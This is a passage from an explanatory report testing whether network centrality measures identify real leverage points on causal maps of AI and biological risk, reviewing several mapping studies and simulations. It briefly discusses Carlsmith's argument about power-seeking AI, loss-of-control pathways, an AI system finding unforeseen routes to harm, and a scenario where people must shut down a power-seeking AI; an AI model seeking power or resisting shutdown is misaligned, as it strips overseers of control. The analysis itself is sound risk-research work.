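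An acyclic map doesn't help an analyst choose a discount, because λ is zero and every α converges. Sharkey suggests one divided by the sum of the two largest eigenvalues, but on an acyclic map that sum is zero, so the formula is undefined. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) uses a default of 1 whenever the largest eigenvalue is below 1. An analyst who followed that convention would get the path counts again, with government coordination ranked first.

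The next table turns Katz centrality into total effects one change at a time. An equals sign marks a tie.

| What the analyst adds up | Order of the nodes | Rank correlation with total effects |
|---|---|---|
| Routes to all nodes, every arrow +0.5 (Katz) | R, O, G, T = S, F = H = E | −0.78 |
| Routes to the catastrophe only, every arrow +0.5 | F = H = E = O, T = S = R, G | 0.45 |
| Routes to the catastrophe only, actual weights without signs | F, E, O, T = H, R, S, G | 0.64 |
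| Routes to the catastrophe only, actual weights with signs | F, E, T = H, R, S, G, O | 1 |

The largest improvement comes from counting only the routes that end at the catastrophe. This requires choosing which node is the outcome, but not estimating strengths. Including the signs moves open publication from third place to last, because its two routes cancel instead of adding up to 0.24.

As with closeness, the analyst has to check which direction of influence the score measures. Sharkey defines a node's Katz score as the influence it receives, as do Clark, Arrigo and colleagues (2025) in *A local eigenvector centrality*. *Economic Networks* distinguishes an outgoing, "hub-based" version from an incoming, "authority-based" one. In the nine-node example, the incoming version ranks the catastrophe first, with a score of 2.875, and gives zero to government coordination, open publication and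 emergency response.

### MICMAC and DEMATEL

Since the 1970s, planners have used the same mathematics in two methods that aren't usually called centrality measures. One is MICMAC, which Michel Godet, a French specialist in long-range planning, helped develop. In its simplest form, participants fill in a matrix with a 1 wherever one factor directly influences another and a 0 elsewhere. The analyst raises this matrix to higher and higher powers until the ranking of the factors stops changing. A factor's row sum measures its influence, and its column sum measures its dependence. Plotting the two sums separates the drivers from the factors that mostly react.

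Each power of the matrix counts the routes of one length, so MICMAC uses the terms of the Katz series separately instead of adding them. If every factor can reach every other and the loop lengths have no common divisor greater than 1, the row sums settle into the same proportions as outgoing eigenvector centrality. They don't settle in the nine-node example. At the fourth power only government coordination has a nonzero score, because only it has a four-arrow route, and at the fifth power every score is zero. The proportions still don't settle after adding H→R. From the third power on, the highest score moves from competitive pressure to government coordination and hostile hands, then to security and open publication, then back to competitive pressure, and this cycle repeats indefinitely.

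In DEMATEL, a method from the Battelle Memorial Institute, experts score the influence of each factor on each other factor, typically from 0 to 4. The analyst averages their scores, divides every average by the largest row sum to get a matrix X, and computes X(I − X)⁻¹, the same sum over all routes. In the resulting matrix, the row sums measure how much influence each factor gives, and the column sums how much it receives. If a factor gives more than it receives, the analyst classes it as a net cause.

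Suppose the experts' averages match the sizes of the weights in the nine-node example. The largest row sum is 1.1, for competitive pressure. After the division, competitive pressure gives the most influence (1.53), followed by open publication (1.02) and government coordination (0.69). Open publication receives no influence, so it also ranks second as a net cause, even though changing it would have no effect on the risk.

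DEMATEL comes closer than MICMAC to what the decision maker needs, because it uses strengths and its matrix contains a column for the outcome. But the analyst usually sums across the row, which loses the separate effect on the outcome. The scores also differ from total effects because they normally have no minus signs and because the division discounts each route by an amount that depends on the busiest factor in the map. Here a one-arrow route keeps 91% of its value and a four-arrow route keeps 68%. If participants added more arrows from competitive pressure, the division would shrink every other route further, even though those routes had not changed.

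### Eigenvector centrality needs loops

Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores. In the outgoing version, the score of node i is

v_i = (1/λ) Σ_j a_ij · v_j

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A. One way to find the scores is to give every node a 1, replace each score with the sum of the scores of the nodes it points to, rescale, and repeat. If every node can reach every other and no weight is negative, a theorem by Perron and Frobenius guarantees a single set of positive scores, up to scale. Negative weights remove that guarantee, so analysts usually drop the signs.

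The formula divides by λ, which is zero on an acyclic map, so the scores are undefined there. In the nine-node example, repeated summing leaves every node with a score of zero after five rounds. Clark and colleagues consider the simplest case, a chain of arrows all pointing the same way, and conclude that no eigenvector analysis is possible. In a single directed loop, every node has the same score.

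Adding one arrow, H→R, to the nine-node example is enough to produce a ranking, as the table shows. The eigenvector scores weight all arrows equally and are scaled so that most of the non-zero scores are 1.

| Node | Total effect without H→R | Total effect with H→R at +0.5 | Outgoing eigenvector score | Incoming eigenvector score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, undetected flaws | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | 1 |
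| E, emergency response | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| T, safety testing | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| H, capability in hostile hands | +0.2 | +0.289 | 1 | 1 |
| R, competitive pressure | +0.16 | +0.178 | 1 | 1 |
| S, security | −0.08 | −0.116 | 1 | 1 |
| G, government coordination | −0.048 | −0.053 | 1 | 0 |
| O, open publication | 0 | +0.053 | 1 | 0 |
| C, catastrophe | – | – | 0 | 2 |

The order of the total effects barely changes. Hostile hands moves ahead of testing. Open publication goes from zero to about +0.053, because the harmful route through hostile hands is now stronger than the helpful one through undetected flaws. Open publication ties with government coordination at the bottom of the order.

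These two are in a five-way tie for the highest outgoing eigenvector score, while undetected flaws and emergency response, the nodes with the largest effects, score zero. The scores' rank correlation with the new total effects is −0.74. A node gets a positive outgoing score only if it is in the loop or leads into it, because routes from any other node eventually end. The route from testing runs through undetected flaws and ends at the catastrophe, so testing scores zero. The eigenvector scores don't depend on the new arrow's strength and would be the same if an expert had added it at +0.01.

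Outgoing eigenvector centrality ranks causal effects correctly in one situation, when the feedback loops in a linear map are close to running away. Paths that go around the loops then account for most of the total effects, so the nodes have nearly the same order for any outcome the loops feed into. The leading eigenvector of the weight matrix gives that order.

For example, raising H→R to +4.5 makes each lap return 90% of the change. The five nodes that eigenvector centrality ranked first then have total effects of 7.4 (hostile hands), 4.32 (open publication), 2.96 (security), 1.6 (competitive pressure) and 0.48 (government coordination) in size. Those of undetected flaws, emergency response and testing stay at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.

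So eigenvector centrality might suit someone who believes that a runaway race dominates AI risk and that the map is close to that tipping point. Katz scores similarly approach eigenvector scores as the discount rises towards 1/λ. Sharkey warns that cycles then repeat endlessly, with each term of the series contributing about as much as the last, and that the process Katz had in mind "loses its meaning".

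### How scores pile up on a few nodes

Eigenvector scores can also mislead on maps with plenty of loops, because they may concentrate on a small part of the network, which network scientists call localisation. The rest of the network then gets scores close to zero, which makes its nodes hard to tell apart. The best-known cause is a hub with links in both directions. The hub and its neighbours pass a high score back and forth, and it grows with each exchange. According to *Network centrality* (2019), this happens when the hub has more than k(k + 1) links, where k is the average number of links per node. If the average is four, the threshold is 20.

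Sharkey describes two further causes that don't require a large hub. To show one of them, Sharkey copied a well-known friendship network of 34 karate club members and joined the two copies through an extra node, which linked to a well-connected member in the left copy and a less central one in the right copy. Because of the choice of a single link, members on the left scored on average about 3.2 times as high as their doubles on the right. A sensible measure would give each member and their double nearly the same score, except close to the join.

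For the other cause, Sharkey joined two random networks of 50 nodes each. One had an average of 6.32 links per node and the other 5.84, a difference of about 8%. Nodes in the denser half scored 7.3 times as high on average. In a causal map, one group of experts may draw its part in slightly more detail than another, and that part could then receive most of the score even if the group knows no more about the risk.

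One remedy is to ignore routes that go along a link and straight back. *Localization and centrality in networks* (2014) tested this on eleven real and synthetic networks. Ordinary eigenvector centrality localised on several, but the remedy left no localisation in the synthetic networks and typically none in the real ones. It did less well in Sharkey's results, where it removed the difference between the two karate clubs but the denser random network still scored 5.7 times as high as the other. *Centralities in complex networks* (2021) also reports that such measures can localise on some networks.

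Sharkey considers Katz centrality and PageRank much more robust than eigenvector centrality, because the discount limits the influence of long routes. This is a good reason to prefer Katz centrality on a causal map, but it doesn't make the Katz score a measure of leverage.

### Models in which spectral targeting is optimal

Economists have proved that spectral scores identify the best targets in some models. In *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) model people who choose how much effort to put into an activity such as crime. Each person gains more from their own effort when their contacts also make an effort. If these mutual gains are not too strong, there is exactly one equilibrium, a state in which nobody would benefit from changing their own effort alone. Each person's effort in this equilibrium is proportional to their Bonacich centrality, which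 is the outgoing Katz score plus one.

A planner who can remove one person should choose the "key player", whose removal reduces total effort the most. This is not always the person with the highest Bonacich centrality b_i. Ballester and colleagues prove that it is the person with the highest value of

b_i² / m_ii

where m_ii is the discounted count of routes from the person back to themselves, including a route of length zero. They give an example with 11 people in which one person connects two tightly knit groups of five. At a discount of 0.1, the key player is someone with a direct link to the connector, who also has the highest Bonacich centrality. At 0.2 that person still has the highest Bonacich centrality, 9.17 against 8.33, but the connector is now the key player, with a score of 41.67 against 40.33.

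The planner also can't always find the best pair by choosing one person at a time. At a discount of 0.2, the connector is the best single choice, but the best pair is one person from each group, without the connector. The same problem could arise in AI policy whenever two interventions overlap, so that targeting the top two nodes in a ranking does less than targeting another pair would.

The strongest theoretical support for eigenvector centrality comes from *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2017), in which a planner changes people's incentives instead of removing anyone. The cost is the sum of the squared changes, so many small changes are cheaper than one large change with the same total. When people's efforts reinforce each other, the best plan for a large budget changes each person's incentive almost exactly in proportion to their eigenvector centrality.

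The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Influence is mutual and equally strong in both directions. For one-way influence, Galeotti and colleagues have to replace the eigenvectors of the network with the singular vectors of a related matrix.
- The planner maximises a total that is proportional to the sum of the squared actions. If the aim is simply to maximise the sum of the actions, the planner should use Bonacich centrality.
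- Efforts reinforce each other. If one person's effort makes a neighbour's less worthwhile, the best plan for a large budget follows the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. It raises the incentives of some people and lowers those of their neighbours.
- The budget is large. With a small budget the best plan also depends on people's initial incentives, and a network with two similar communities needs an especially large budget before eigenvector centrality takes over.

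A network of AI developers who react to each other's spending might come reasonably close to these assumptions, but a causal map of AI risk doesn't, because it has one-way arrows, mixed signs and a single outcome.

The reasoning behind the proofs still applies if we change the planner's aim. Suppose the cost is the sum of the squared pushes on the nodes and the aim is to lower the catastrophe node as far as possible. The best push on each node is then proportional to its total effect, in the direction that lowers the risk. In the nine-node example, a planner who lowers undetected flaws by 0.4 units would also raise emergency response by 0.3 and testing by 0.2, make smaller changes to other nodes, and leave open publication unchanged. If costs rise linearly instead, the whole budget should go to the node with the largest effect per unit of cost, as long as that node can still move. In both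 cases, the best targets depend on total effects and costs, which centrality scores don't include.

Damonte and colleagues study a planner who wants to reduce volatility, meaning the random variation that shocks cause in a network. Their centrality measure can be adapted to the planner's aim, and the best targets have the highest value of

centrality × size of the shock ÷ √cost

A small budget should go entirely to the node or nodes with the highest value, and a larger one should also reach others. The order in which nodes are targeted depends on the planner's aim. In a star network with equally strong influence in both directions, the planner should start with the hub to reduce total variation across all nodes, but with the outer nodes to reduce differences from the average.

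If the planner cares only about variation in a single node, this adapted centrality is the size of each node's total effect on that node. The rule then resembles the formula for leverage, with the size of the shock in place of the achievable shift and the square root of the cost in place of the cost itself. But damping the shocks would make the level of risk more predictable without lowering its average, and most AI policies are meant to lower the average.

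### Screening causal loop diagrams

Analysts who look for leverage points in a large causal loop diagram usually read it by eye or use mapping software that doesn't show its calculations. A 2026 proposal, *Screening potential leverage points in complex systems using an analytical framework*, offers an open alternative written in Python. It combines incoming eigenvector centrality with scores for influence and dependence, and looks for the smallest set of variables that accounts for most of the total eigenvector score. The analyst then checks how these variables relate to the feedback loops and common patterns of system behaviour. Stakeholders can supply weights, but they don't have to.

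The incoming version is a surprising choice for finding levers because it gives high scores to nodes that receive influence. In the nine-node example with H→R added, the catastrophe has the highest score, two-sevenths of the total. The smallest set of nodes with more than half the total would be the catastrophe and any two of the five nodes tied for second place. Government coordination, open publication and emergency response all score zero, as they do on betweenness, because no arrows lead to them.

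Still, the incoming scores do better than the outgoing ones in this example. Their rank correlation with the total effects is 0.40, because several of the nodes that receive influence are also close to the catastrophe. That correlation depends on where the outcome is in the map, which the formula doesn't include. Emergency response still scores zero, although it has the second-largest effect. The separate influence scores could recover some of the missing levers if the analyst doesn't discard them at the eigenvector stage.

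Localisation is a more serious problem when the goal is to find a small set of variables. A densely drawn part of the diagram can concentrate most of the score in a few variables, which can look like a clear result. An analyst could test for this by removing a few doubtful arrows and checking whether the same variables still hold most of the score.

The proposed screen, which is still being tested on a large diagram from a project called REGENYSYS, is meant to produce hypotheses for later simulation, not to prove that a variable is a leverage point. Used this way, it could save modelling effort on a diagram with hundreds of variables, provided the modellers also simulate some of the variables it screens out.

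## What have centrality rankings of AI risk maps said so far?

Researchers have mapped AI risk for at least a decade, mostly to organise debates or find places for safeguards. At least two studies have also singled out nodes by their position in the network. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) looked for AI milestones with many outgoing arrows. *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling* (Marx, 2026) ranks the nodes of a map of biological risks by betweenness and by two measures that use probabilities and harms. Marx's study is more useful for judging centrality because it ranks the same nodes in several ways, but it was a weekend project and its numbers came from a language model.

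### Counting arrows on a map of milestones

Cremer and Whittlestone wanted early warnings of transformative progress in AI, which they called canaries. They started from interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience, who named the main limitations that kept machine learning from matching an average adult on the cognitive skills needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer and Whittlestone turned these limitations into a map of about 29 milestones and drew the arrows themselves. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The arrows have no numbers, and they warned that numbers might give a false sense of certainty on such broad questions.

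A milestone could qualify as a canary if it has many outgoing arrows or is a bottleneck that later milestones can't bypass. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested three candidates: forming abstract representations, reasoning about things that can't be seen directly, and flexible memory. Flexible memory has five outgoing arrows, to abilities such as continual learning and reasoning by analogy.

Out-degree is better suited to choosing milestones to monitor than to choosing interventions. If many abilities depend on flexible memory, progress on it is worth knowing about, even if nobody can slow it down. Mistakes in monitoring also do less harm. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend a low threshold for canaries, because monitoring a few unimportant milestones is less harmful than missing an important one. A policy aimed at the wrong node, by contrast, could use up the whole budget.

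Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that regulators could restrict research on a canary (a milestone that serves as a warning sign) as well as monitor it, which would make it a point of intervention. The arrow counts are weak support for such restrictions. Human-level AI isn't a node on the map, so a milestone's out-degree doesn't show how much it contributes to human-level AI. Cremer and Whittlestone also warn that later research could add arrows and so change which milestones qualify as canaries. AI systems have since reached several of the milestones, including reading comprehension and visual question answering, so someone could now check whether the suggested canaries came first.

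### Maps of arguments

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) presents a much broader map, based on a literature review and discussions with experts. It builds on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. The map runs from general beliefs about intelligence, through possible routes to advanced AI and the effects of safety research, to scenarios in which humans lose control.

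Its arrows show which hypotheses affect the probability of which others, and they need not be causal. A high centrality score on such a map could identify a question on which many arguments depend, but answering that question doesn't necessarily change the risk. For example, the project planned to include what *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* calls "meta-uncertainties", such as how reliable long-term forecasting is. That uncertainty affects almost every conclusion in the model, so it could easily become a hub if someone drew it as a node, but no policy on forecasting would make AI much safer.

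The software can store probabilities and is designed to calculate the likelihood of different failure scenarios. But when the project published its plans for collecting expert judgements, it had tested its methods only internally. It was starting with an exercise in which people sort cards of AI safety terms into groups, because experts disagreed about what some of the terms meant. If the project had asked for probabilities at that stage, experts would have been answering different questions.

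Building such models by hand is slow, so *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. Meyer reports that in the first attempt, about half the nodes were subtly wrong, some arrows pointed backwards, and repeated runs produced different structures. Meyer then had the language model extract the structure first and the probabilities afterwards. Where the text gives no probability, the software uses the least informative value. The software's network library can compute centrality, but Meyer mainly proposes using the networks to compare worldviews, evaluate policies and connect to prediction markets.

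Meyer's main test case is Joseph Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI is an existential risk. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the thesis, presents it as a chain of six claims:

1. People develop transformative AI this century (0.80).
2. The systems pursue objectives in the world (0.95).
3. They have incentives to seek power (0.40).
4. They are capable enough to be an existential threat (0.65).
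5. They are misaligned despite safety efforts (0.50).
6. The result is catastrophic (0.65).

The chapter puts the total risk at about 5%, although these numbers multiply to 6.4%.

If we draw the claims as six nodes in a row, their betweenness scores are 0, 4, 6, 6, 4 and 0. Incentives and capability tie for first only because they are in the middle, and listing the same claims in a different order would change the ranking. But halving any one of the six probabilities halves the risk, as with the steps of a cyberattack.

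Trees that divide catastrophe into mutually exclusive scenarios are even less suitable for centrality rankings. Their arrows lead from a broad scenario to narrower versions of it, so a scenario's score depends mainly on how finely the tree divides it.

The forecasting project in *Conditional Trees* used another kind of tree, with questions as nodes, and chose them by the value of the information they would provide. Interviews with 21 AI experts and 3 highly skilled generalist forecasters produced 75 questions whose answers would change the participants' views about AI risk. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the method produced questions with nine times the information value of standard ones from forecasting platforms.

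### Pathways to specific harms

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) borrows diagrams from engineering. It uses fault trees, which start from a disaster and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it, and influence diagrams, which can include decisions. It shows interventions as well as causes. Even without numbers, the models are meant to aid communication and guide action.

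Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, drew flowcharts for six risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- sudden loss of control
- gradual loss of control
- environmental damage
- geopolitical conflict

Each pathway leads from a hazard to an event and then to its consequences. In the weapons pathway, the hazard is an AI model that can help with such weapons, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin's flowcharts are meant to help people find safeguards for each stage of a scenario. They have no numbers and aren't meant to represent the size of the risk.

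Nodes shared by several of these risks would be natural candidates for intervention, but the risks are drawn in six separate flowcharts. To find the shared nodes, an analyst would first have to decide which boxes in different flowcharts represent the same thing, and Marx's study shows how much that decision can affect a ranking.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, do put numbers on pathways. They adapt a method from nuclear power and aerospace in which engineers estimate the probability of each sequence of events that could lead to an accident, then add safety measures at the critical points. Because AI has too little historical data for precise probabilities, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude.

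They also object that an AI system, unlike a power grid, might look for and find a route to harm that the mapmakers hadn't considered. This objection applies to every map in this section. They compare modelling modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic. Apparent bottlenecks are therefore especially doubtful when the threat is the AI system itself.

Experts can also fill in a matrix instead of drawing arrows. Koessler and Schuett mention a 2023 application of cross-impact analysis to AI, in which experts judge how events affect each other's likelihood. The matrix resembles the ones that MICMAC and DEMATEL use, so an analyst could rank its rows the same way but would face the same problems.

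| Map | Who made it | Size | Numbers | What it uses to pick out nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cremer and Whittlestone | Two researchers, using 25 expert interviews | About 29 milestones | None | Outgoing arrows and bottlenecks |
| *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* | A project team, with expert input | Several linked sub-models | Optional probabilities | Designed to estimate failure scenarios |
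| Meyer | Language models, from texts | Depends on the text | Probabilities | Designed to compare arguments and policies |
| Chin | One researcher | Flowcharts for six risks | None | Safeguards for each stage |
| *Conditional Trees* | 24 experts and forecasters | 75 questions | Probabilities | Value of information |
| Marx | Language models, from one report | About 265 nodes | Probabilities and harms in dollars | Betweenness, Birnbaum importance and value of information |

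### How Marx built a map automatically

Marx wanted to know whether language models could build a large risk model and show which parts deserved attention. The write-up covers biological risk because Marx entered the project in a hackathon on AI and biology in April 2026. Marx also applied the method to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and put those results in the project's code repository.

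The biological map is based on a US report, the *National Blueprint for Biodefense*. Claude Code, an AI programming agent, read the report and wrote 50 causal chains. Each chain starts with a source, such as a gap in hospital planning, passes through one to five intermediate nodes and ends in a harm. Four of the 50 sources mention AI, so the results are mostly about biodefence in general.

A program then joined the chains by merging nodes that meant the same thing. It converted each label into a list of numbers representing its meaning and picked the most similar pair. A language model proposed a shared label, and a second call to the same model scored the merger from 0 to 10. The program merged the pair if the score was at least 8 and the merger created no loop. It then moved on to the next pair.

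In Marx's test, the scorer accepted 74% of 50 pairs that should have merged and 16% of 50 that shouldn't have. Over about 1,500 steps, the map shrank only from roughly 285 nodes to 265. Marx concluded that the threshold had been too strict to demonstrate much merging, and said it wasn't clear when the process should stop.

### Why betweenness grew as the nodes merged

Both the highest betweenness score and the average non-zero score rose as the program merged nodes. Marx attributes this to the growing number of bottlenecks.

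Merging two nodes can quadruple their score. In a separate chain of six nodes, for example, the third has two nodes before it and three after it, so it lies between 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. If we merge the third nodes of two such chains, the new node has four nodes before it and six after it, so it lies between 4 × 6 = 24 pairs.

The merger also creates routes that neither chain contained, because the first source can now cause the second harm. If all the probabilities are small and the two chains are otherwise alike, the expected harm in the whole model roughly doubles. This is correct if the two nodes are the same event, but otherwise the map contains a bottleneck that doesn't exist and overestimates the risk.

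Part of the growth also comes from scaling. NetworkX, which Marx used, normally divides betweenness by the number of ordered pairs of other nodes, so going from 285 to 265 nodes raises every score by about 16% even if no paths change. The highest score ended at around 0.0008, which corresponds to the most central node lying on the shortest paths between about 55 of the 69,000 possible pairs.

### Birnbaum importance

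Marx asked a small, inexpensive language model to estimate the probability that each node occurs if at least one of its causes does, and the size of each harm in dollars. Each estimate was a range, and Marx ran 1,000 simulations with values drawn from these ranges. Using one probability per node keeps the model simple, but a node is then no more likely with ten active causes than with one.

Birnbaum importance comes from reliability engineering, where Z. W. Birnbaum proposed it in the 1960s to measure how much each component matters to a system. Marx defines it as

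Birnbaum(X) = E[H | X = 1] − E[H | X = 0]

where H is the total harm and E means the expected value. The measure is therefore the difference in expected harm between the node being on and being off.

Marx describes this as the harm that a perfect intervention would prevent by holding the node off. That is true only if the node would otherwise certainly be on. If it is on with probability p, then

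harm prevented = p × Birnbaum(X)

In Carlsmith's chain, counting the catastrophe as one unit of harm, the first five claims have Birnbaum scores of 0.08, 0.08, 0.21, 0.33 and 0.65. The scores rise because later claims leave fewer steps before the catastrophe. But later claims are also less likely to come true, and multiplying each claim's score by its probability always gives 6.4%, so preventing any one of the steps removes the same risk. On a single chain, Birnbaum importance is therefore higher near the end and betweenness is higher in the middle, but neither pattern is a reason to intervene there.

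The formula has another problem when two nodes share a cause. In the nine-node example, competitive pressure reduces both testing and security. Low testing is therefore a sign of weak security, and a simple comparison of cases with high and low testing would attribute some of security's effect to testing. To avoid this, the analyst has to set the node to on and off in the model without changing its causes.

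### The value of learning more

Marx's third measure is the expected value of partial perfect information, usually shortened to EVPPI. It estimates how much harm we could avoid by learning the true value of one uncertain quantity before choosing what to do:

EVPPI(X) = min_a E[H(a)] − E_X[ min_a E[H(a) | X] ]

Here a is an intervention, and X is the uncertain number attached to a node. The first term is the expected harm if we choose the best intervention now, and the second is the expected harm if we learn X before choosing.

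Suppose a government can fund either more safety testing or better emergency response in the nine-node example. Testing would lower the risk by 0.2 units. Emergency response would lower it by either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, for an average of 0.3. If the government has to choose now, it should choose emergency response. If it can first find out how well emergency response works, it will choose testing if the value is 0.1 and emergency response if it is 0.5, for an average reduction of (0.2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.35. The information is therefore worth 0.05 units of risk. If the two possible values were 0.25 and 0.35 instead, emergency response would always be the better choice and the information would be worth nothing.

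EVPPI therefore identifies what to study, which may differ from what to change. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reports, for example, that experts in the forecasting project would put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 23.4% if people had to shut down a power-seeking AI system before 2050, and at 10.5% otherwise. The shutdown would be very informative, but preventing people from shutting the system down would hardly make anyone safer.

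The value also depends on which interventions are available. Marx doesn't list the ones the calculation compared, which makes the EVPPI ranking hard to interpret.

### How the three rankings compare

The table lists the ten highest-ranked intermediate nodes on each measure, with some labels reworded. An index case is the first known patient in an outbreak.

| Rank | Betweenness | Birnbaum importance | EVPPI |
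|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Index case undetected | Vaccine effectiveness declines | Unmitigated first-wave transmission |
| 2 | Pathogen spills over to humans | Variant re-imported | Uncontrolled first wave |
| 3 | Vaccine effectiveness declines | Unmitigated first-wave transmission | Contradictory policies between agencies |
| 4 | Contact tracing fails | Uncontrolled first wave | Vaccine development and trial delays |
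| 5 | Sustained human transmission | Sustained transmission resumes | Unmitigated foreign outbreak |
| 6 | Domestic chain of transmission | Unmitigated foreign outbreak | Inconsistent public messaging |
| 7 | Gap in medical countermeasures during response | Regulatory authorisation delay | Variant re-imported |
| 8 | Circulation in animals undetected | Return to non-drug measures only | Mistimed interventions |
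| 9 | Return to non-drug measures only | Vaccine development and trial delays | Contact tracing fails |
| 10 | Variant re-imported | Pork supply chain disruption | Transmission within hospitals amplified |

Betweenness and Birnbaum importance share three of their top ten. Five of the top ten on each measure are outside the top fifty on the other, including the first two on betweenness.

The top fifty nodes by betweenness and the top fifty by Birnbaum importance have 18 nodes in common. Two lists of fifty drawn at random from the map's roughly 170 intermediate nodes would share about 15, so on this map a node's presence in one list says very little about whether it is in the other. The lower half of the betweenness list mostly follows the order of the original chains, which suggests that many of those nodes are tied and that the cut-off at fifty is partly arbitrary.

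Five of EVPPI's top ten are also in the top ten for Birnbaum importance, and two are in the top ten for betweenness. The larger overlap with Birnbaum importance isn't surprising, because it and EVPPI use the same estimated probabilities and harms. Only the re-importation of a variant is in all three top tens.

Much of the disagreement comes from the harms at the ends of the chains. The undetected index case is on a chain that ends in deaths from a regional outbreak, which rank 22nd of the 36 harms that Marx charts. Three of the six nodes with the highest Birnbaum importance lead to the top-ranked harm, deaths from an epidemic wave in a country that imports a new variant. Those positions depend heavily on a single dollar estimate from a language model. Using dollars also puts pork industry losses on the same scale as deaths, which is how a supply chain disruption reached the top ten.

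The decline in vaccine effectiveness ranks high on both measures because it is where the chain from a foreign outbreak meets another damaging chain, in which a pathogen mutates during the response. Betweenness can identify a good target where damaging chains cross, but it is just as high where minor ones do.

As in the nine-node example, all 50 sources have a betweenness of zero, including several that a government could change directly. The lack of a vaccine platform prepared in advance, for example, has the second-highest Birnbaum importance of any source. AI influence operations rank 13th by Birnbaum importance, the highest of the four AI-related sources. The other three, which rank 26th, 34th and 38th, are AI forecasting tools, weak regulation of AI in the life sciences and reliance on AI for clinical decisions.

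### How much weight the results can bear

The poor agreement is only weak evidence against betweenness, because the Birnbaum ranking is not a reliable standard. Nobody checked the probabilities or harms behind it against data or expert judgement, and it favours nodes near the ends of chains. Multiplying each Birnbaum score by the probability that the node is on would remove that bias and make the comparison fairer.

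The problems with merging and with the sources are better evidence because they follow from how betweenness works and would remain even if every estimate in the model were perfect.

Marx acknowledges the study's limitations and advises against basing decisions on its estimates or rankings. Claude Code wrote nearly all the code, and Marx hadn't fully reviewed it before the deadline. Marx isn't an expert on biological risk and couldn't judge the quality of the chains. The language models repeatedly refused to discuss dangerous biology, so the map may leave out some of the most serious risks.

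No one can exactly repeat the extraction of the chains, because it took place in an interactive session. A useful next step would be to extract the chains from the same report several times and compare the rankings. If the undetected index case ranked first in one run and outside the top fifty in the next, its rank would depend more on the extraction than on the risk.

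## Do central nodes prove to be the important ones when rankings are tested?

Marx's comparison couldn't show whether betweenness works, because nobody knows the true effects of the nodes on a map of biological risks. In other fields, researchers have tested centrality on systems they could simulate, run or observe. Centrality did poorly in most of these tests, but very well in a study of climate-model code.

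### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with a system whose true effects are known, usually because someone built it. The analyst then ranks the nodes without using those effects and checks whether the ranking beats chance. In a system of 50 nodes, a random pick will be the most influential node 2% of the time, so a measure that finds it 4% of the time is nearly useless even though it is twice as good as chance.

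The test must also measure effects on whatever the decision maker wants to change, not on the system as a whole. A centrality measure should beat simple rules as well as chance. In the nine-node example, ranking nodes by their distance from the catastrophe did better than betweenness.

Checking whether rankings are consistent is a weaker test. *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams* reports that betweenness and closeness gave unreliable results across different diagrams of the same system. Some of the rankings must therefore have been wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which ones.

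### Random systems with known effects

Psychologists and neuroscientists often treat central symptoms or brain regions as causally important. This led Dablander and Hinne to run a large simulation, reported in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference* (2019). They generated random acyclic systems of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 nodes. Like the nine-node example, the systems were linear, with random noise representing any influences left out. They drew the link weights from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 27% were negative.

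The systems had four kinds of layout:

- random networks, in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to have a link
- small-world networks, which combine tight clusters with short distances
- power-law networks, in which a few hubs have most of the links
- geometric networks, in which nodes are more likely to have a link if they are close together

Dablander and Hinne generated 500 systems for each combination of size, layout and arrow density, with densities from 0.1 to 0.9. The only exceptions were small, sparse power-law networks, which are impossible to construct.

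Dablander and Hinne then drew 5,000 observations from each system and estimated a network from these data alone. In such a network, an undirected line joins two nodes if they are still correlated after accounting for all the others. They computed five measures on it: degree, strength (the sum of the sizes of a node's weights), closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality.

The simulation measured a node's true influence by cutting all its outgoing arrows and calculating how much the joint behaviour of the variables changed. A simpler standard, which adds up the sizes of a node's average effects on the nodes it points to, led to the same conclusions. In the nine-node example, this standard would rank competitive pressure first, at 1.1, and open publication second, at 0.9, although changing open publication has no effect on the risk. The simulation therefore tests whether centrality finds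 nodes that influence the system in general, which is an easier task for centrality than finding leverage on one outcome, as earlier sections showed.

Even so, the results were weak. The average rank correlation between centrality and true influence was between 0.3 and 0.5, and the middle 80% of runs ranged from about −0.1 to 0.7. In systems with 30 or more nodes, the correlation fell as density rose and eventually became negative. In most settings, the most central node was no more likely than a random node to be the most influential. A ranking with an overall correlation of 0.4 can still have a poor choice at the top, which is the part a decision maker with one budget mostly cares about.

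Dablander and Hinne explain that when links have no direction, a node with many causes looks the same as a node with many effects. In a large, dense system, the nodes at the end of the causal order have high centrality because of their many causes, even though they have little or no influence.

### Why eigenvector centrality did better

Eigenvector centrality was the exception. Its correlation with true influence was always positive and rose with density in the larger systems. It was also better than the other measures at finding the most influential node.

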